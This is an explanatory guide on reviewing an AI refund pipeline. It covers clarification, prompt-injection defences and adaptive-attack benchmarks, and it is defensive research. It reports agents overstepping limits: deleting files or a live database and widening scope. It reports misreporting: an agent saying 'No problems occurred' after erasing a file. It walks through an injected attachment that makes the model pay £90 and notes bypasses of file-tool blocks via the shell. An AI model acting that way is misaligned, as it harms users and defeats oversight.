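Stopping makes sense when nobody can answer a clarifying question, or when the customer doesn't reply. If passing a case to staff costs £7 and a mistake costs £60, the shop should pass the case on whenever the chance of error is above about 12% (£7 ÷ £60). An overnight job that can't contact customers might hold these cases until morning.

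This rule depends on a good estimate of p, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. If the stated confidence is 95%, the shop will calculate an expected loss of 0.05 × £60 = £3 and not ask. If the model is actually wrong 30% of the time, 100 such requests will cost £1,800, compared with £400 for asking every time. The shop will make the same mistake whenever the stated confidence is above 93.3%.

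The model's confidence estimate must be even more precise when mistakes cost more. If a wrong reading cost £600, the pipeline would have to ask unless it was more than 99.3% sure. The shop would then have to rely on the model to tell 99% confidence from 99.9%, which is a lot to expect when it is rating itself.

The shop can check these numbers against past cases. Suppose staff find 40 ambiguous requests where the model's reported confidence was 95%, and the model misread 12 of them. The error rate is then 30%, with a plausible range of roughly 18% to 45% for a sample this small. Even at 18%, acting would cost about £11 per request, so the shop doesn't need a larger sample to decide.

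The shop doesn't need the probability for the blue items if code prompts the customer to clarify whenever several items fit, as suggested in the pipeline map. That won't work for "like last time", because code can't list everything the customer might mean.

### What trained clarification methods achieve

The rule above assumes that the answer to a question will improve the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help the agent choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would only tell it more about the user.

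CLEAT trains an agent to ask a question only when it is likely to improve the outcome. During training, it runs the task several times from the same point in a conversation, with the user's hidden goal held fixed. The agent asks a particular question in some runs and continues without asking in others. The difference in average results is the value of that question. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict this value, while the agent learns from the same results how to use the answers. After training, the controller chooses the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

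The comparison has to change as the agent learns, because a question that once helped may become unnecessary when the agent gets better at the task, and another may become useful when the agent gets better at using answers. In tests covering six settings, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points when the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training.

With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. On a test of whether the agent could distinguish incomplete instructions from complete ones, it scored 84.0%, compared with 77.5% for the next best method.

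The gains were much smaller in customer service. On simulated retail tasks, the setting most like the refund pipeline, CLEAT raised the pass rate from 20.9% to 32.5%, so the agent still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. Another trained method reached 30.0%. On telecom tasks, CLEAT's lead was less than one percentage point, which is too small to mean much given the variation between runs.

Asking some useful questions is also easier than asking all the necessary ones. In one benchmark of requests with missing information, CLEAT resolved every missing point in 34.9% of tasks but gave a correct final answer in 48.4%, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent clarified the whole request.

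Another method tested in the experiments is close to the rule for the blue items: the agent asks when it estimates that the benefit is high enough. Compared with the untrained model, this method raised the travel score from 26.7% to 49.2% but lowered the score in a setting called Telepathy from 49.1% to 39.0%, so an asking rule that works well on one kind of task can hurt performance on another.

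All these results come from simulated users, and the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are good evidence that a small model can learn to ask better questions, but they don't show how far a much larger current model would improve or how patient real customers would be. Training also requires many replays of the same conversation with the same hidden goal, which is hard to arrange with live users. A shop that buys access to a model will usually find it easier to change the harness than to train the model.

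### Practices for reviewing the interpretation stage

The most direct test uses paired requests. The reviewer writes a complete request, removes one detail at a time and decides in advance what the pipeline should do with each version.

| Message | Order | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "The £90 blue item arrived broken, please refund my card" | Two blue items | Prepare a £90 refund and pass it to staff for approval |
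| "The blue one arrived broken, please refund my card" | Two blue items | Ask which item |
| "The blue one arrived broken, please refund my card" | One blue item, at £40 | Refund £40 without asking |
| "The blue one arrived broken, please refund me like last time" | One blue item, no earlier refund | Ask what the customer wants |

The third row detects a pipeline that asks too many questions. For the second and fourth rows, the reviewer should also answer the pipeline's question and let the run continue, to check whether the pipeline uses the answer correctly. AM-Bench did not do this.

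Paired tests fail if the missing detail is still available somewhere else. In one AM-Bench task, the reduced request no longer named the right data source, but the tool name "task_read_primary_data" was still a hint. The reviewer should compare the whole prompt in both versions, including tool descriptions and error messages, and make sure the edit hasn't added a new hint. Reviewers also tend to remove only the details they already know are important. Real messages that led to a follow-up question or complaint are a good source of others.

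A second practice is to make the model record its reading before it acts, with a source for every field.

| Field | Reading | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | £40 item or £90 item | "the blue one"; two matching items on the order | Ask |
| Reason | Damaged before delivery | "arrived broken" | Accept |
| Remedy | Refund, method unclear | "like last time"; no earlier refund on file | Ask |

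Code can check that the quoted words appear in the message, but it can't always determine whether they support the model's interpretation. If the model wrote only "£90 item" and quoted "the blue one", its choice would still be a guess even though the quotation was real. Code should therefore search the order for other items that match the quoted words.

Wen and colleagues traced each word in an agent's searches to the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had found. When questions lacked scope or precise terms, usually more of the words could not be traced to any of these sources. Reviewers could treat a rise in untraced words as a sign that a model is filling gaps from its background knowledge, though harmless synonyms would also be untraced.

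Before an expensive step, the pipeline can ask the user to confirm its interpretation: "We will refund £90 to your card for the larger blue item. Is that right?" The message has to include the detail that distinguishes the possible readings. A customer could confirm "we will refund your blue item" while thinking of the smaller one. The code should also take the item and amount from the same record that the payment tool will use. Otherwise, the shop may issue a different refund from the one the customer approved.

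Some customers will click "yes" without reading, particularly if the shop asks for confirmation every time. Read-back also can't detect a dishonest answer. A customer whose £40 item broke might confirm the £90 one, so the shop may still want a photograph.

Input format checks come first. Code can reject an empty message, an unreadable attachment or an order number with too few digits before the model interprets the request. These checks use few resources, and they would have caught the scanned PDF that one program in the 2024 survey treated as an empty file. If they are too strict, they will reject valid requests, such as one with spaces in the order number.

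Format checks, including those on a model's replies, can't detect an unclear message in a valid format. The fixes in Chen and colleagues' study follow the same pattern. Developers merged changes to the harness for 22 of the 62 bugs involving unexpected argument values, often by checking the values before running the tool. They merged harness changes for only 11 of the 67 bugs in which the model ignored an instruction.

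All of these practices can miss unwritten constraints. The customer doesn't know that refunds above £50 need approval, so asking the customer or reading back the request won't reveal the rule. Such rules belong in the stage contract, with code to enforce them where possible.

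## Checking for instructions hidden in the input

The refund pipeline could mistake the old case note that reads "offer store credit" for an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker causes this kind of confusion deliberately. Developers can make such attacks less likely and less harmful, but nobody has found a way to make the model itself immune to them.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

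The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of text, and the labels that mark one passage as rules and another as a customer's document are just part of that text. Training makes the model more likely to follow these labels but does not guarantee that it will.

Developers often compare this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program first sets the structure of the command and leaves gaps for the values. The database then treats anything in a gap as a value, even if it looks like a command.

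The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database processes commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, and a developer can't reserve any part of a prompt for values. He concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. A developer who expects an equivalent fix might install a filter and consider the problem solved.

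David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. For example, a customer who can't send money from a shop's account might write text that tricks a model with access to the account into sending it. David C advises limiting the likelihood and damage of such attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

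Injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker writes the instruction in the user's own message. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the pipeline reads while working, such as an email or a product description, and the user may not know it is there.

Most of the research below is about indirect injection, with the user assumed to be honest. That assumption isn't safe for the refund pipeline, because its user is a customer who could gain from a false refund. Either the customer or a third party could have written the text in an attachment, but the shop doesn't have to find out which, because neither has the authority to approve a refund.

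### One attachment in the refund pipeline

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the £40 item and attaches a courier's damage report. The report contains text that the model reads as a command to refund the £90 item and treat the case as approved. The pipeline is still the original one, so the model fills in every field and the £50 rule exists only in the prompt.

Code extracts the report's text and passes it to the first call along with the customer's message. The model returns a record with the £90 item and the word "approved". The record passes the format checks, and the item is on the order.

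The second call receives the record but not the report. The injected instruction now looks like ordinary pipeline data, so the model calls the payment tool with an amount of 90.00. In the third call, the model receives the record and the payment result, and writes a polite reply confirming a £90 refund.

As with an ordinary misreading, the record, payment and reply all match. Searching the prompt that led to the payment for suspicious text would find nothing, because only the first call received the report. The reviewer has to trace the item and the approval back to the text they came from.

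The changes suggested in the pipeline map would stop this payment. If code accepts an approval number only from the staff system, the word "approved" in the record has no effect. But the attachment could still change the reason for returning a £40 item from "changed mind" to "damaged". The resulting payment is within the shop's limits, so the code would allow it.

### Defences inside and outside the model's reading

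*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-band defences, which work on the model or the text it reads, from out-of-band defences, which leave the model unchanged and restrict what its replies can do.

The in-band family includes:

- training, which teaches the model to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in a document;
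- warnings, which tell the model not to obey instructions in the text that follows;
- delimiters, which mark where outside text begins and ends;
- detectors, which look for injected instructions and remove or flag them before the model reads the text.

All four can reduce the number of successful attacks, but none is guaranteed to stop them all, because each depends on a model, or a classifier trained on examples, to judge the text correctly. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways.

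The number of attempts also matters. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so some cases evidently resisted repeated attacks. Even so, the rate for one attempt is a poor guide for a shop that lets customers send as many messages as they like.

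One of the three main forms of out-of-band defence is a set of permission rules that specify which tools the model may call and with what arguments. Another separates the plan from the untrusted data. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CaMeL, in which one model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside text. Another model reads the outside text but can't call tools. Code checks where each argument came from before a tool runs.

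The third form tracks where values come from without separating the models. ROPE, for example, blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted text instead of the user. In the refund pipeline, code could attach a source to every value and require the price to come from the order database and the approval from the staff system.

Tracking becomes harder once a model has processed the text. If the first call reads the message and the damage report together and returns an item number, code can't determine which passage led to that number. To be safe, the system has to mark the whole record as untrusted.

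The shop can't block every payment that depends on untrusted text, because it has to act on a customer's claim that an item arrived broken, and that claim is untrusted too. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for out-of-band defences. The shop's best option is to decide field by field what untrusted text may supply. The customer's text may supply the reason for a refund, but never the amount, the approval or the account that receives the money.

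### How Progent controls tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between an agent and its tools. The program follows a policy, a list of permission rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on its arguments.

1. Before the agent starts, a model writes a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has not yet seen any outside text.
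2. When the agent proposes a tool call, code checks the rules that forbid calls and then the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. By default, the agent then receives an error message explaining why and can try something else.
3. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need updating. It sees the call but not the result, which might contain an injected instruction. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy.
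4. Code compares the two policies. If the new one permits nothing that the old one blocked, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

In the last step, an SMT solver, rather than a model, compares the two policies. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy. The change is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. The solver checks whether P′ allows any call that P doesn't.

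Applied to the refund pipeline, the process might look like this.

| Event | Proposed change | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | Allow the agent to read this customer's order | Starting policy | Takes effect |
| The order contains a matching £40 item | Allow refunds of up to £50 on this order | Expansion | A rule written by the shop approves it |
| The customer confirms the item | Allow only a £40 refund for that item | Narrowing | Takes effect at once |
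| An attachment leads the policy model to propose a £90 refund | Allow a £90 refund | Expansion | Staff refuse, and code blocks the payment |

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink but can't grow without approval. The first policy may still be wrong, and the person approving expansions may still make bad decisions.

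The first policy is a particular problem for the shop. Progent derives it from the user's request on the assumption that the user is honest, so a dishonest customer could influence it from the start. The shop should instead put its main limits in Progent's generic policy, a fixed set of rules that people write by hand. Progent applies these rules first, and no policy the model writes can allow a call that they forbid.

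On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. The test simulated a careless user by approving every policy expansion automatically, so the solver blocked none of them and the result depended on a model writing narrow enough policies. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make during a run.

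*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because the policy updates depend on a model ignoring malicious instructions in tool results. The solver addresses the second problem only if a person or a fixed rule blocks bad expansions.

Progent also isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, or attacks that change only what the agent writes. In the refund pipeline, it could block the £90 payment but would miss a false damage claim on the £40 item or a sentence injected into the reply.

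### What the restrictions cost

A defence can prevent every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything, so a reviewer also needs to know how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. Easy test tasks can hide a loss of usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In the others, an agent can look safe by sticking to its first plan.

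The AgentDojo environments also contain few legitimate instructions from outside sources. These are common in ordinary use, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction loses little performance on AgentDojo but may fail on a real website.

Li and colleagues built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful outside instruction. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

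Ma and colleagues ran Progent on both sets without any attacks. On three of AgentDojo's task groups, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of tasks with no defence and 63.2% with Progent. On the 60 harder tasks, Progent reduced the number GPT-4o-mini completed from 28 to 4, and the number Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 22 to 1. Progent's policy model has more difficulty predicting which calls a task will need when there are more tools. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 26 of the 60. Some of the researchers behind ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

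CaMeL can be even more restrictive. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers found that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. But on Li and colleagues' harder tasks, agents using CaMeL completed none with any model. Ma and colleagues left it out of their runs on those tasks because it needs extensive policies for each setting.

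The refund pipeline has few tools and nearly always follows the same order, so it probably resembles AgentDojo more than it resembles the harder tasks. Strict permissions should therefore interfere with it relatively little. The shop can check this by running ordinary requests through the protected pipeline, including some whose attachments contain legitimate instructions, such as a courier's directions for returning a parcel.

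### Tests against attackers who adapt

Many early results came from fixed attacks, which researchers had written before building the defence. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed and try another. Narisetty and colleagues describe earlier research in which adaptive attackers broke twelve published in-band defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for many of those defences.

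AutoDojo tests this difference on a wider range of defences. Ma and colleagues gave an attacking program six rounds to revise its text. The program didn't know which defence it faced and saw only how often each version succeeded. The researchers tested ten defences and five models on 389 attack cases in banking, workplace messaging and travel. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
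|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts delimiters around tool results | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Removes sentences that a detector flags | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a detector flags | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that a detector flags | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
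| DataFilter | Uses a model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Uses a model to check actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from untrusted data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Fixed tests can mislead. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. DataFilter and ProtectAI were also considerably less effective against adaptive attacks. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL remained effective, although CaMeL completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

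Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because the program had to produce new text and couldn't reuse the fixed attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures, 8.2% for Progent, is the better estimate of the risk.

Progent's resistance was also less uniform than the table suggests. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the fixed one on three of the other four models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the fixed attack. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against a cheaper policy model than the one in the final test, so an attacker working against the real configuration might have done better. They ran each test only once, so small differences mean little.

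Attacks succeeded more often when requests were open-ended. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything with open-ended requests such as "do all the tasks on my list", which leave the choice of action to outside text. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases and 87.5% of open-ended ones. Progent usually removed this gap, but not on DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the adaptive attack succeeded in 5 of the 24 open-ended cases (21%), compared with 4.6% of all cases. Those 24 cases come from only four requests, so the exact rate is uncertain.

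Asking for clarification may carry its own risk. The same paper cites Sehwag and colleagues, who found that agents become much more susceptible to injection while clarifying an ambiguous request. If the refund pipeline asks which blue item the customer means, it should look for the answer only in the customer's next message, not in an attachment or an old note.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist fixed attacks better. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of them with no defence at all, so a low attack success rate on that model is little evidence that a defence works. DeepSeek V4 Pro also resisted most fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard in place. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that a capable attacker could get current models to follow instructions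 in tool output, including models that had looked robust in public tests.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that both ran the agent and wrote the policies. They used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and repeated the test three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the policy.

| Task group | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
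|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but this is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to mislead the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. The third group also lowers the averages without testing the defence, because no attack succeeded there even when Progent was off.

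Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that develops security tools for agents, and they describe the results as preliminary. Their results and AutoDojo's both support using permission rules, but neither test included an attack designed to stay within the actions the rules allow.

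### Checking that the test measured an attack

All these percentages depend on the test delivering the hostile text and recognising a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one injection benchmark and found that it often did neither.

The benchmark inserted its hostile text only if a description field contained one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it left the text out without reporting an error. As a result, 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted those runs as attacks.

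It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required the same tool. By that measure, every correct refund in the shop's pipeline would count as a successful attack, because it calls the payment tool.

Shaw scored the same records of 258 attack runs in two ways. Looking only at the tool's name gave an attack success rate of 21.7% (56 runs), while checking whether the arguments matched the attacker's goal gave 1.2% (3 runs).

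The original benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the corrected test, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. This doesn't show that the model is safe, since the test used a fixed set of attacks and a different text might have worked.

The benchmark also made defences look worse, because it counted ordinary errors, such as a missing file, as legitimate actions that a defence had wrongly blocked. Even an agent with no defence received a high score for wrongful blocking.

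Shaw's study covers one benchmark with five tools, and other benchmarks may not share these faults. A reviewer can still check any test for them by confirming that the hostile text reached the model, then judging what actually happened. For the £40 refund with the altered damage report, the reviewer would run a copy of the pipeline that can't move real money, and would save every prompt, proposed call, completed call and reply.

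| What the records show | What it means |
|---|---|
| The hostile text isn't in the prompt, and no detector removed it | The test is invalid |
| A detector removed the text | The detector caught this wording |
| The text reached the model, which proposed the correct £40 refund | The model resisted this wording |
| The model proposed £90, but code blocked the payment | The model failed and the permission rule worked |
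| The payment tool sent £90 | The attack succeeded |
| The tool sent £40, but the reply or case note repeats the injected claim | The attack succeeded without changing the payment |

The reviewer should check the payment record and the stored case note directly, because the agent's account may be incomplete. In the one attack that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra in Shaw's tests, the agent told the user only that it had completed the requested task. Blocked calls are also worth an alert once the pipeline is live. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal the attempt before it succeeds.

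When none of 43 test attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends to 8.2%. A pipeline in which 5% of such attacks succeed would pass all 43 tests about one time in nine (0.95⁴³ ≈ 0.11), so the shop should keep its code checks on payments even if every test attack fails.

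## Checking the choice of action

A pipeline can read a clear request correctly and still take the wrong action, even with no attacker involved. Suppose the customer confirms that the £90 blue item arrived broken, and the record shows this. The decision step might still call the payment tool for the £40 item.

Two studies describe faults of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of agents damaging files. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running software systems. The table compares cases from both papers, and from the bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, with similar faults in the refund pipeline.

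| Fault | Reported case | Source | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | An agent deleted files that the user wanted to archive | Zhong and colleagues | The customer asks for a replacement and gets a refund |
| Wrong target | An agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database | Ji and colleagues | The payment is for the £40 item, though the record names the £90 one |
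| Widened scope | An agent with permission to delete only its own files deleted all the project's code | Zhong and colleagues | The model refunds the whole order |
| Wrong use of a tool | A command to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for | Zhong and colleagues | The model cancels the order to return the money, which also stops a later delivery |
| Valid form, wrong value | A message contained backticks, and the command line ran the text between them as a command | Chen and colleagues | The model sends 90 to a tool that counts in pence, so the customer gets 90p |
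| Ignored rule | Codex overwrote a user's changes without asking | Chen and colleagues | The model pays £90 without staff approval |
| Endless retries | Gemini CLI kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file | Chen and colleagues | The model keeps resubmitting a refund that the payment company has rejected |

### How a missing argument became a null value

CrewAI issue 668 shows how harness code can turn a small error by the model into a failure. CrewAI has a tool that lets one agent ask another agent, called a coworker, a question. The model called the tool but left out the coworker's name. The harness filled the gap with None, Python's null value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code then tried to check how the name began, which Python can't do with None. The user saw only the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'".

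The harness could have detected the missing name before it ran the tool. It could then have sent the model an error identifying the missing argument and a list of available coworkers, which would have given the model a fair chance of correcting the call. Chen and colleagues describe a similar fix to Gemini CLI, which now rejects a request to read a file if the path is undefined.

The null value in issue 668 at least caused a visible error. It would do more harm in a tool that accepts it as a valid instruction. Suppose the shop's refund tool refunds the whole order when the item number is missing. If the model leaves the number out, the tool pays £130 for both blue items and returns a success code. The reviewer should therefore check what each tool does when an argument is missing, and make an argument compulsory if leaving it out widens the scope of the action.

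### Evidence from damaged files

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports on 13 agent harnesses, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers excluded cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

The model was a cause in 168 reports. It took a wrong action in 130 of them. Among those, it pursued the wrong goal in 76, went beyond the task's scope in 50 and misused a tool in 27 (some reports count more than once). It failed to follow instructions in 56 reports. Injected instructions played a part in only 21, so most of the model's failures in this collection happened without an attacker.

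The harness was a cause in 218 reports, more than the model was. That count includes protections that worked as designed but covered too little, and 130 reports of fixed policies that were too loose or too strict for the task, so it isn't a count of harnesses with defective code. User review was a cause in 105 reports, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

In 68% of the incident and attack reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent declared "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

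Like the counts of bug reports, these figures aren't failure rates, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced note. An AI agent produced many of the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. The study is better evidence of how actions go wrong than of which failures are most common.

### Wrong targets and widened scope

Ji and colleagues measured two of these faults with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of a project or restarting a test server. They wrote each task's instruction in 32 versions, varying how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared, live one (two levels). The correct action and the surroundings stayed the same across all 32 versions.

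The researchers gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of harness and model, with no human approval of individual actions. A script compared the system before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, changed the wrong object or gone beyond the necessary scope.

Depending on the combination, agents made at least one of the last two mistakes in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The second range is higher because agents often asked a question, stopped at a plan or otherwise made no change.

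An unclear target did the most damage. The figures below cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| Instruction | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Scope too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Uses the vaguest description of the target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

Even when the instruction named an exact target, agents overstepped in nearly a third of these runs. Some of those instructions were vague about the intended action, so this figure isn't a failure rate for fully clear requests. Still, naming the target is not enough to limit what an agent does to it.

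Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or live systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. So a reviewer can't assume a model will take more care with a £900 payment than with a £9 one.

Scope errors were also more common when the tools could reach more. The rate was 14.4% to 37.6% for tasks that changed one contained object, such as a file or a release. It rose to 59.8% for managing live services and traffic, and to 77.2% for shared infrastructure, where one setting can affect many users.

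The benchmark used simplified systems and accepted only one correct action per task, so it may have marked some reasonable alternatives as errors. Two of its three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small. The third, DeepSeek-v4, most often performed only the correct action (36.8% of runs), but it also went too far most often (44.4%), largely because it acted in many more runs than the others.

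### The same rule in a prompt and in code

The original refund pipeline gives the model a rule that staff must approve any refund above £50. The model will usually follow this rule, but if it did so as often as the agents in AM-Bench followed stated restrictions (98.7% of runs), the pipeline would send about 13 of every 1,000 refunds above £50 without approval.

Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored a written rule and 28 in which the rule was no longer in the prompt. Harnesses shorten long conversations to make room for new text, and this can delete a rule. A better model might ignore fewer rules, but it still couldn't follow one that the harness had deleted.

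The shop can enforce the rule in code just before the payment:

1. The model proposes a refund and gives the item number.
2. Code looks up the price and any earlier refunds on the order.
3. If the new payment would take the order's total refunds above £50, code looks in the staff system for an approval.
4. If it finds none, it makes no payment and passes the case to staff.

The table compares the two versions of the rule.

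| Proposed payment | Rule only in the prompt | Check before the payment |
|---|---|---|
| £90 refund, no approval | The model usually asks staff but sometimes pays | Code blocks it |
| £90 refund, with "approved" in the model's record | The model probably pays | Code blocks it, because the staff system has no approval |
| £90 refund split into two payments of £45 | The model may treat each as below the limit | Code blocks the second, because it adds up the refunds |
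| £40 refund for the wrong item | The model pays | Code allows it |
| £90 refund for the wrong item, approved by staff | The model pays | Code allows it |

The £40 payment passes because the rule checks only the amount. If the record correctly names the £90 item, a second check can catch the mistake by comparing the item in the payment call with the item in the record. If the record names the same wrong item as the payment call, both checks will pass.

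A rule in code also has to cover every route to the same effect. In 77 of the file-damage reports, a harness controlled its own file tools but not the command line. If it blocked an agent from reading a file with the file tool, the agent could still print the contents with a shell command. Another 52 reports involved filters that checked a command's wording. Blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting the same file. The shop should put its £50 check in front of the payment service itself. If the check covers only the refund tool, the model could still send £90 through a tool for goodwill payments.

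This evidence supports enforcing rules in code, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test the same rule with and without enforcement in code. Some rules are hard to express in code. After Codex overwrote a user's changes, the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Developers said that 22 of the 67 bugs in which the model ignored an instruction needed to be addressed at that level, compared with 5 of the 62 bugs involving unexpected argument values.

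The shop should also keep the sentence in the prompt, because it lets the model send most large refunds straight to staff instead of first proposing a payment that the code will block.

### Checks before and after the payment

The reviewer can go through the remaining protections in roughly the order in which a payment meets them.

The first safeguard is to use typed arguments. The refund tool should accept only item numbers from the customer's order and reject a call with no item number. The name of any amount passed between programs should include the unit, as in "amount_pence".

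The next check compares the call with current records. Staff may have refunded the item by phone since the pipeline read the order, so code should read the refund history again immediately before paying. It should also lock the order while it checks and pays. Otherwise, two requests could both find no earlier refund and both pay.

Up-to-date records don't help if the model misunderstands them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that needs to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". It takes the name to mean that the system is still compiling these backups, but they are the database's only working restore points. The agent has permission to delete them, and its command is valid. Code could prevent this loss by refusing to delete the last restore point, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

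Least authority means giving each part of a program only the permissions its task needs. For example, the payment tool could be allowed only to return money to the original card. It should act on a single item, because a mistake can affect more if the tool can edit whole orders or change the refund policy. The UnderSpecBench results on shared infrastructure also support narrow permissions.

In a dry run, the tool reports what it would do without doing it. If the item number is missing, the report might read "2 items, £130", which code can compare with the single item in the record. The report must come from the tool, since the model might describe the intended payment instead of the one it requested. A person or program also has to act on the result. In the OpenCode harness, Codex-5.1-mini stopped at an analysis, plan or dry run in 25.7% of runs and left the task unfinished.

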